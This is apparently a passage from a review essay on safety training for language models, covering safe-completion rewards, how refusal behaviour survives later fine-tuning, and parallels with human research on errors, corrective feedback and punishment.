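During SFT, the model learns to choose between answering fully, giving general guidance without operational details, and declining with a brief reason and constructive alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the safety score multiplied by the helpfulness score. A response with a clear or severe violation gets a safety score of 0, while one with a minor violation gets a score between 0 and 1. A response can get a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

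Suppose an overview of car theft gets a helpfulness score of 0.8 and a safety score of 1, for a reward of 0.8. A version with one slightly too specific detail might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, for a reward of 0.63. Complete theft instructions get a reward of zero. A model that usually gives complete instructions can therefore earn a higher reward by making its answers safer, even before they are fully safe.

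A graded penalty can also leave an unsafe response with a higher reward than a safe one. If the safe overview had scored only 0.6 for helpfulness, the slightly unsafe version would have received the higher reward. Graded penalties therefore depend on accurate scores and must be large enough to outweigh the extra helpfulness of a minor violation.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One learned to either comply or refuse, and the other went through safe-completion training. The team tested both on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful, especially for malicious requests, where they averaged more than one point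 higher on a four-point scale.

That last gain is less impressive than it sounds because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2 points, so a model could gain a full point just by adding advice. The small improvements on harmless and ambiguous requests are better evidence of whether users got the help they wanted.

Human reviewers gave similar results without seeing OpenAI's policy. They compared answers to 2,000 requests related to illegal activity.

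| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that reviewers considered safe | 87% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which the answer was more helpful | 30% | 53% |

The reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers from the safe-completion model. When another model graded only the unsafe answers, it found less severe harm in those from the safe-completion model. Attack success rates don't capture this advantage, because a vague hint and a complete set of instructions count equally as failures.

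The safe-completion model did worse than the refusal model in one area, giving slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, which would fit a reward that tolerates small violations, but they didn't test this explanation.

Biology questions are a harder test because a detailed answer to an innocent-sounding question can be dangerous. On 620 requests related to biological risks, the two versions were about equally safe, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point. OpenAI also used this method to train GPT-5. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these requests, 14.7% posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of the unsafe answers from o3, which had refusal training. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence for the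 method.

The experiment shows the value of changing what counts as a mistake. Refusal training can penalize a careful overview of car theft for not being a refusal, while safe-completion training rewards it. Because both versions went through SFT and reinforcement learning, the experiment doesn't show whether corrections or penalties work better.

### Whether a boundary survives later fine-tuning

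Developers often fine-tune a model after its safety training, for example to improve its mathematics or adapt it to a company's documents. This can weaken a behavioral boundary even when the new data is harmless. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, from November 2026, attributes part of the problem to stock refusals. The researchers trained one model to answer every harmful request with the same refusal, and another to answer them all with one unrelated sentence. Both models learned their sentence within about 100 training steps. A model can learn such a response without connecting it to the content of the request, and the researchers argue that this makes the response easy to overwrite.

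For comparison, they asked chat models to explain how and why each request was harmful, and used the explanations as corrected answers. They trained three pretrained models on 1,000 harmful and 9,000 ordinary requests, then fine-tuned them on another 10,000 ordinary requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer before and after the fine-tuning.

| Model | Stock refusals | Explanations |
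|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained on explanations were safer than those trained on stock refusals, both before and after the later fine-tuning, but they didn't always retain their safety better. Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose by 30 percentage points with explanations and 26 with stock refusals, so the advantage of explanations came from starting out safer. The evidence of better retention is clearer for Llama, whose rate rose by 26 points with explanations and 38 with stock refusals.

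The researchers expected corrected answers to last longer when the original model assigned them a high probability. Within each combination of model and dataset, those with lower perplexity under the original model tended to last longer (correlations between 0.49 and 0.67). Across all the experiments the correlation was only 0.28, so other properties of the answers must matter too.

Models rarely gave harmful answers after preference training, but did so much more often after later fine-tuning on ordinary data. After DPO on standard pairs, a Mistral chat model gave harmful answers to 0.1% of the test requests, and the later fine-tuning raised this to 75.4%. Choosing both answers in each pair from the model's own samples reduced the final figure only to 71.3%. For Vicuna, another chat model, the rate rose from 7.6% to 48.5% with standard pairs and from 3.5% to 45.8% with the model's own answers.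 These models had different starting points from the ones in the SFT experiment, so the figures can't show which method's effects last longer.

How a developer does the later fine-tuning may also matter. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used six methods to fine-tune chat models, already safety-trained by their makers, on the same tasks. The methods left the models about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks when there was little data, but vulnerability grew fastest under SFT and DPO as the data increased. After 800,000 tokens of math training, a Llama-3.1-8B trained with ORPO solved 60.0% of the math problems, and 8.7% of attacks against it succeeded. Training with inoculation prompting, which adds instructions requesting unwanted behavior to some training examples, led to a similar attack success rate (9.3%), but the model solved many more of the math problems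 (73.5%).

These differences are less consistent than they appear in the summary. On engineering, legal and cybersecurity tasks, all six methods had average attack success rates between 10.8% and 12.4%. In mathematics, training with a KL term, which keeps the model close to its original version, had the highest average (11.5%), although Vennemeyer and colleagues describe this method as protective.

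ORPO's success may be partly due to its training pairs, which included unsafe answers as the worse ones, so the model continued to receive some safety training while it learned mathematics. DPO used unsafe answers in the same way without the same benefit, which suggests that continued penalties help more when the loss also directly promotes the good answer.

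## What studies of human learners say about errors and punishment

The behaviorist B. F. Skinner equated errors with punishment, which he thought could inhibit behavior but didn't help people learn. Albert Bandura, known for work on learning by imitation, wanted teachers to guide learners past "costly errors and needless toil". Early theorists also worried that making an error would entrench it. Metcalfe and colleagues (2024) report that later experiments have largely shown the opposite. People usually remember a right answer better if they got it wrong first, as long as they are then corrected.

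In experiments on people, a researcher can tell one group only that an answer is wrong and give another group the right answer. This separates the two kinds of feedback quite cleanly, and the difference between them resembles the difference between a penalized and a corrected mistake.

### Wrong guesses before the answer

In *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009) tested whether a failed attempt helps or harms later learning, so they needed questions that people would almost always get wrong. In two experiments they asked about invented history, such as which peace treaty ended the Calumet War. In four others they showed a word such as "whale" and asked for a related word. The correct answer was a weak associate that few people would guess, such as "mammal".

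People guessed the answers to some questions before seeing them, and saw the other answers together with the questions. They later remembered more of the answers they had guessed wrong than of those they had only been shown. The researchers left out the rare cases in which someone guessed right. Those pairs were probably the easiest to remember, so leaving them out should have lowered recall in the guessing condition.

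One explanation is that guessing brings related ideas to mind, often including the right answer, which makes that answer easier to learn when it appears. If so, a wrong guess should help mainly when the learner already associates the question with the answer.

*When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study* (Hays, Kornell and Bjork, 2012) found that a failed attempt improved memory when the answer followed immediately. When the answer was delayed, the benefit disappeared on the usual kind of test.

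People learn much less from an error when they aren't shown the right answer. Pashler and colleagues (2005) taught people words in Luganda. Showing them the right answer after an error greatly improved their memory a week later, while telling them only that they were wrong helped no more than giving no feedback. Uncorrected errors can also persist. Roediger and Marsh (2005) gave students a multiple-choice test without feedback, and the students later gave some of its wrong options as answers to open questions.

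The Luganda experiment is a close human parallel to comparing corrections with bare penalties in language models, and its results clearly favor correction. But penalties are at a disadvantage in vocabulary learning, because a word could have thousands of meanings and ruling out one tells the learner very little.

### Errors that people felt sure about

An answer that someone gives confidently is usually the one that comes to mind most easily, so confident errors ought to be the hardest to correct. Butterfield and Metcalfe tested this in 2001 and found the reverse, which they called the hypercorrection effect. People answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and saw the right answer whenever they were wrong. On a later test they wrote down three possible answers to each question and starred the one they believed. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2006), in *The correction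 of errors committed with high confidence*, give the results:

| Confidence in the wrong answer | Corrected on the later test | Old error among the three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 61% | 51% |
| Medium | 81% | 86% |
| High | 87% | 77% |

These figures are rough because only 23 people made errors at all three confidence levels. They still show that people hadn't forgotten their confident mistakes. Many could write down both the old error and the right answer, and tell which was which.

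Butterfield and Metcalfe considered several explanations for why people are more likely to correct errors they were confident about. The old error might remind people of the right answer, but the effect was about as strong when they didn't write the error down. Confident errors might also come from easier questions on familiar subjects, where people already half know the answer. This explains part of the effect. When the researchers controlled for question difficulty, the average correlation between confidence and later correction was only 0.11, though still reliably above zero.

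The third explanation is that people are surprised to learn that a confident answer was wrong, and so may pay more attention to the right one. To test this, researchers often played a tone while the right answer was on the screen and asked people to detect it. People missed the tone more often after a confident error. They also did better later on questions where they had missed the tone, as we would expect if the right answer had taken up their attention.

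### When people learn better without errors

Errorless learning is a way of teaching that prevents as many mistakes as possible. Researchers first used it with animals and then with children who had learning difficulties. Its best-known success came in 1994, when Baddeley and Wilson taught lists of words to people with amnesia. In one condition, people saw the start of a word, such as "QU", and guessed until the experimenter revealed the answer. In the other, the experimenter gave the answer immediately. Page, Wilson and colleagues report in *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?* that all 16 people with amnesia learned better without guessing.

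Baddeley and Wilson explained this by distinguishing explicit memory, which is conscious recollection, from implicit memory, which affects what people do without conscious recollection. After someone wrongly guesses "quote", implicit memory makes the word come to mind more easily next time, and a person who can't recall that it was wrong has no way to reject it.

Hunkin and colleagues (1998) disputed this, arguing that the benefit comes from whatever explicit memory people with amnesia still have. They tested implicit memory by asking people to complete a pattern of letters, and found that avoiding errors made no difference to it. Page and colleagues pointed out a flaw in this test. If the learner guessed "arches" and "arrows" before hearing the right answer, "artist", the later pattern might be "– – T – S –". Neither wrong guess fits that pattern, so the test couldn't detect any interference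 from them.

Page and colleagues then tested 23 people with memory impairments, 9 of them severe. Both the severe and moderate groups did better after learning without errors. They were good at recognizing the right words among others, unless those included their own earlier guesses. The severe group had almost no memory of where a word had come from. This supports Baddeley and Wilson's view, since people with almost no explicit memory still benefited from avoiding errors.

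Baddeley and Wilson's healthy younger and older adults also remembered more after learning without errors, although people with amnesia showed the effect most strongly, as Lubinsky, Rich and Anderson (2009) note in *Errorless learning and elaborative self-generation in healthy older adults*. This seems to contradict the experiments in which wrong guesses helped, but the materials may explain the difference. "Whale" and "mammal" are related in meaning, so a wrong guess about one can bring the other to mind, whereas "quote" and "queen" share only their first letters, so guessing one mostly creates a competitor for the other.

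Lubinsky and colleagues also separated making errors from taking an active part, which most studies of errorless learning combine. In one condition, people worked out the right word from clues, such as "peel" and "fruit" for a word beginning with "BAN", and the experimenters encouraged them to answer only when they were sure. Producing the right word this way increased the benefit of avoiding errors when people later recalled it with clues. Some of the benefit that other experiments attribute to errors may therefore come from the effort of producing an answer.

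### Errors in training courses and classrooms

Error management training is meant for practical skills, such as using new software, which are broader than memory for single words. Trainees get basic information and difficult tasks but no step-by-step instructions, so they make many errors. The trainer tells them to expect errors, with slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!", and doesn't help when one occurs, so they have to work out what went wrong from how the software responds.

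*Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. Each study compared error management training with a method that didn't encourage errors. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers favor error management training.

| Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.44 |
| Performance after training | 0.56 |
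| Test tasks similar to the training tasks | 0.20 |
| Test tasks that needed new solutions | 0.80 |
| Other group also explored freely, without encouragement to make errors | 0.19 |

An effect of 0.80 means the average trainee did better than about 79% of the comparison group. Studies that measured performance during training found no significant benefit, so a trainer who looked only at progress during the course might have abandoned a method that improved later performance.

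The large figure includes the effects of both free exploration and hearing that errors are welcome, since error management training usually differs from step-by-step instruction in both ways. When the other group also explored, the difference fell to 0.19. Keith and Frese also used only the hardest test when a study included tests of differing difficulty, which probably favored error management training. Results varied too, and in one study of database searching, people with step-by-step guidance did better by about 0.75 standard deviations. Search results don't clearly show whether a search was good, and across the studies, error management training had a significant benefit only when the task gave clear feedback. But the difference between clear and unclear feedback wasn't itself significant.

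Of the 24 studies, 21 taught people to use software or search databases, and the other three used decision-making tasks on a computer. Keith and Frese also describe a related experiment in which Joung and colleagues (2006) trained firefighters with stories based on real incidents. One group read stories in which the officer in charge made mistakes, such as underestimating the resources needed, and the other read only success stories. The firefighters who had read about mistakes later found more problems in new scenarios, without having made any of the errors themselves.

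Teachers can also use other people's errors by showing students worked solutions that contain mistakes. Children who compared right and wrong ways of placing decimals on a number line learned more than children who compared two right ways (Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, 2012). Students who found, explained and fixed errors in decimal problems did no better than other students immediately afterward, but they did better on a later test (Adams and colleagues, 2014). In Große and Renkl's experiments (2007), students who already knew the subject well gained from a mixture of right and wrong solutions, while weaker students did better with right solutions only. Highlighting the errors helped the weaker students.

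These studies support showing learners mistakes along with corrections or explanations. None of them tests punishment, and in most of them the learner has a good reason to want to find the error.

### Why people may learn less from failure

Being told "wrong" can affect people in ways unrelated to the information it conveys. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019) isolated these effects in *Not Learning From Failure* by asking questions with only two possible answers. Someone who hears that one answer is wrong can infer that the other is right, so "right" and "wrong" convey the same information. In *Oops!*, Eskreis-Winkler describes a study in which more than 300 telemarketers were given ten such questions about customer service.

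Across five studies with 1,674 participants, people did worse on a later test after being told they were wrong than after being told they were right. They also remembered fewer of their own choices. This held even when the researchers paid people to learn, and when learning from failure took less mental effort than learning from success. The researchers think that failure threatens people's self-esteem and makes them stop paying attention, which is supported by the finding that people learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes. *You Think Failure Is Hard? So Is Learning From It* (2022), by the same researchers, compares this with other ways people avoid bad news, such as investors not checking their accounts when the market falls.

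*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* offers a less interesting explanation for part of the result. People who learn nothing from feedback may stick with their first answer, which in one of the main tasks counts as correct after success and wrong after failure. If half of each group learned the answer and the other half stuck with their first choice, the success group would score 100% and the failure group 50%, even though both groups learned equally well.

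*Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently"* accepts that consistency explains the results in some versions of the task but denies that it does in the original. The consistency objection is strong because it needs no assumption about self-esteem, but it doesn't easily explain why people learned equally well from others' successes and failures.

Later experiments replicated the effect and found ways to weaken it. In *Failure to Learn From Failure Is Mitigated*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) ran two preregistered experiments with 520 participants. The effect shrank when they described the outcome as a loss or told people the right answer explicitly. The explicit answers added no new information, because people could have found the right answer by reversing their own choice, but many apparently didn't.

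*Learning from failure* (2024) describes six more experiments with 1,306 participants. People learned less from failure whether the feedback referred to "your answer" or "the answer", and whether they expected the task to be easy or hard. The last experiment, which used a rule-based task and brief instruction, found limits to the effect. The difference in test scores is therefore fairly reliable, but its cause remains disputed. Replications that use similar scoring can all share the same flaw, and changing "your" to "the" should have made a difference if self-esteem were very sensitive to wording.

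*Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (2026) puts less emphasis on threat. It argues that failure, like unsolicited advice, offers lessons that people weren't looking for and may not want. On this view, the trainees in error management courses learn well partly because someone told them to look for the lesson.

### Threats, punishment and reasons

The experiments described so far concern knowledge and skill. Research on how children learn not to do something they want to do is more relevant to behavioral boundaries.

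In 1963, Aronson and Carlsmith asked 22 preschool children to rank some toys, then forbade each child to play with one they liked. In the mild version, the experimenter said playing with it would be annoying. In the severe version, the experimenter threatened to be very angry, take all the toys away and never come back. Each child went through both versions, some weeks apart, and was left alone with the toys after each threat. No child played with the forbidden toy either time.

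The difference appeared when the children ranked the toys again. After the mild threat, 8 of the 22 liked the forbidden toy less than before, and after the severe threat, none did. Aronson and Carlsmith explained this with the theory of cognitive dissonance, the idea that people try to make their attitudes fit their actions. A mild threat gives a child a less obvious reason than a severe one to leave the toy alone, so the child may decide that the toy wasn't so good after all. Freedman (1965) found that a mild threat also affected behavior for longer. Weeks later, when another adult let the children play with anything, those who had heard the mild threat were far less likely to choose the forbidden toy than those who had heard the severe one.

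These studies are small, and they concern threats that nobody had to carry out. A mild threat also has to be strong enough to keep the child from playing with the toy, because otherwise the child has no restraint to justify.

Parke (1969) punished young boys with an unpleasant buzzer when they chose certain attractive toys. Parke varied how loud the buzzer was and whether it sounded as the boy reached for the toy or only after the boy had picked it up. Some boys also heard a reason not to touch the toys, such as that they might break. Parke then left each boy alone with the toys and recorded how much the boy played with them.

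When boys were given no reason for leaving the toys alone, the loud buzzer worked better than the soft one, and early punishment worked better than late punishment. Boys who were given a reason touched the toys less overall, and loudness and timing mattered much less for them. A child who hears only a buzzer has to work out what was wrong, which is easier if the buzzer sounds at the start of the forbidden act. An explanation gives the child this information directly. The boys who heard a reason also heard the buzzer, so the experiment doesn't show that reasons make punishment unnecessary.

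### What could carry over to language models

A match between these findings and results from model training suggests, but doesn't prove, that people and models learn in similar ways, because similar behavior can have very different causes. The most plausible parallels depend on how much information the learner gets, and such effects don't require a human mind.

A two-answer question shows this exactly. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer a probability of p and the right one 1 − p. The unlikelihood loss on the wrong answer is

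−log(1 − p)

and the SFT loss on the right answer is also −log(1 − p). The two methods therefore change the model in exactly the same way. People can learn different amounts from "right" and "wrong" in this situation, but the model can't. The failure experiments therefore give no reason to expect penalties to work badly on models. With more than two answers, the losses differ because the penalty no longer identifies the right answer. That is a fair parallel with the Luganda experiment, but only a partial one, because a model can fall back on other answers it has already learned, as in Zhu and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

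Errorless learning is meant to prevent wrong guesses, which leave a trace in a person's memory even if nobody responds to them. A language model's answer doesn't change its parameters unless a developer then trains on it, so letting a model make mistakes is harmless in itself. The danger comes from ordinary training on the bad text. A model that learns to write insecure code along with its warning label somewhat resembles a person who remembers a wrong guess but not that it was wrong. The parallel with human memory is closer within one conversation, because the model's earlier mistakes remain in the text it reads and can influence what it writes next.

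In studies of hypercorrection, people corrected confident errors more often than less confident ones, which surprise and prior knowledge could explain. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also makes larger updates for confident errors, but a larger gradient alone doesn't reproduce the effect. Suppose there are two answers, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.05. One SFT step of size 1 raises the right answer's logit by 0.95 and lowers the wrong one's by the same amount, which brings the right answer's probability to 0.26. If the right answer starts at 0.40, each logit changes by only 0.60, but the probability rises to 0.69. The confident error is harder to correct, despite the larger update, because the right answer starts at a much lower probability.

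People seem to learn more easily from other people's failures than from their own, perhaps because their self-esteem isn't at stake. Language models, however, often benefit from training on their own answers (on-policy training), which show the mistakes they are likely to make. A developer who followed the human results would therefore have little reason to train on-policy.

Keith and Frese's results are most useful for language models as advice about measurement. Their trainees' advantage was largest on new kinds of task and didn't show up during training. Kutasov and colleagues saw something similar when two kinds of training gave equally low rates of misbehavior on familiar tests but different results in a broader audit. The causes may have little in common, because Keith and Frese think trainees learn to control their frustration and to plan and check their work, and a model could at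 most learn to plan and check.

Fear and self-justification are poor guides to how strongly to penalize a language model. A low reward changes the model's parameters through the loss, whether or not the model has anything like an attitude to the forbidden answer. The forbidden-toy experiments with children therefore don't predict that a mild penalty will affect a model for longer than a severe one.

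Parke's finding about reasons may carry over a little further to language models. The boys could use the explanation because they already knew what "fragile" meant and could guess why an adult would care. Language models have learned much about such reasons from text, and in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, adding reasons to refusals reduced over-refusal in all three models. But a model trained on the sentence that a toy might break may learn only to repeat it before refusing, whereas a boy who hears it can decide to protect the toy. Testing this would require new requests in which the reason no longer applies, such as one about a toy that looks just as delicate but is made of steel.
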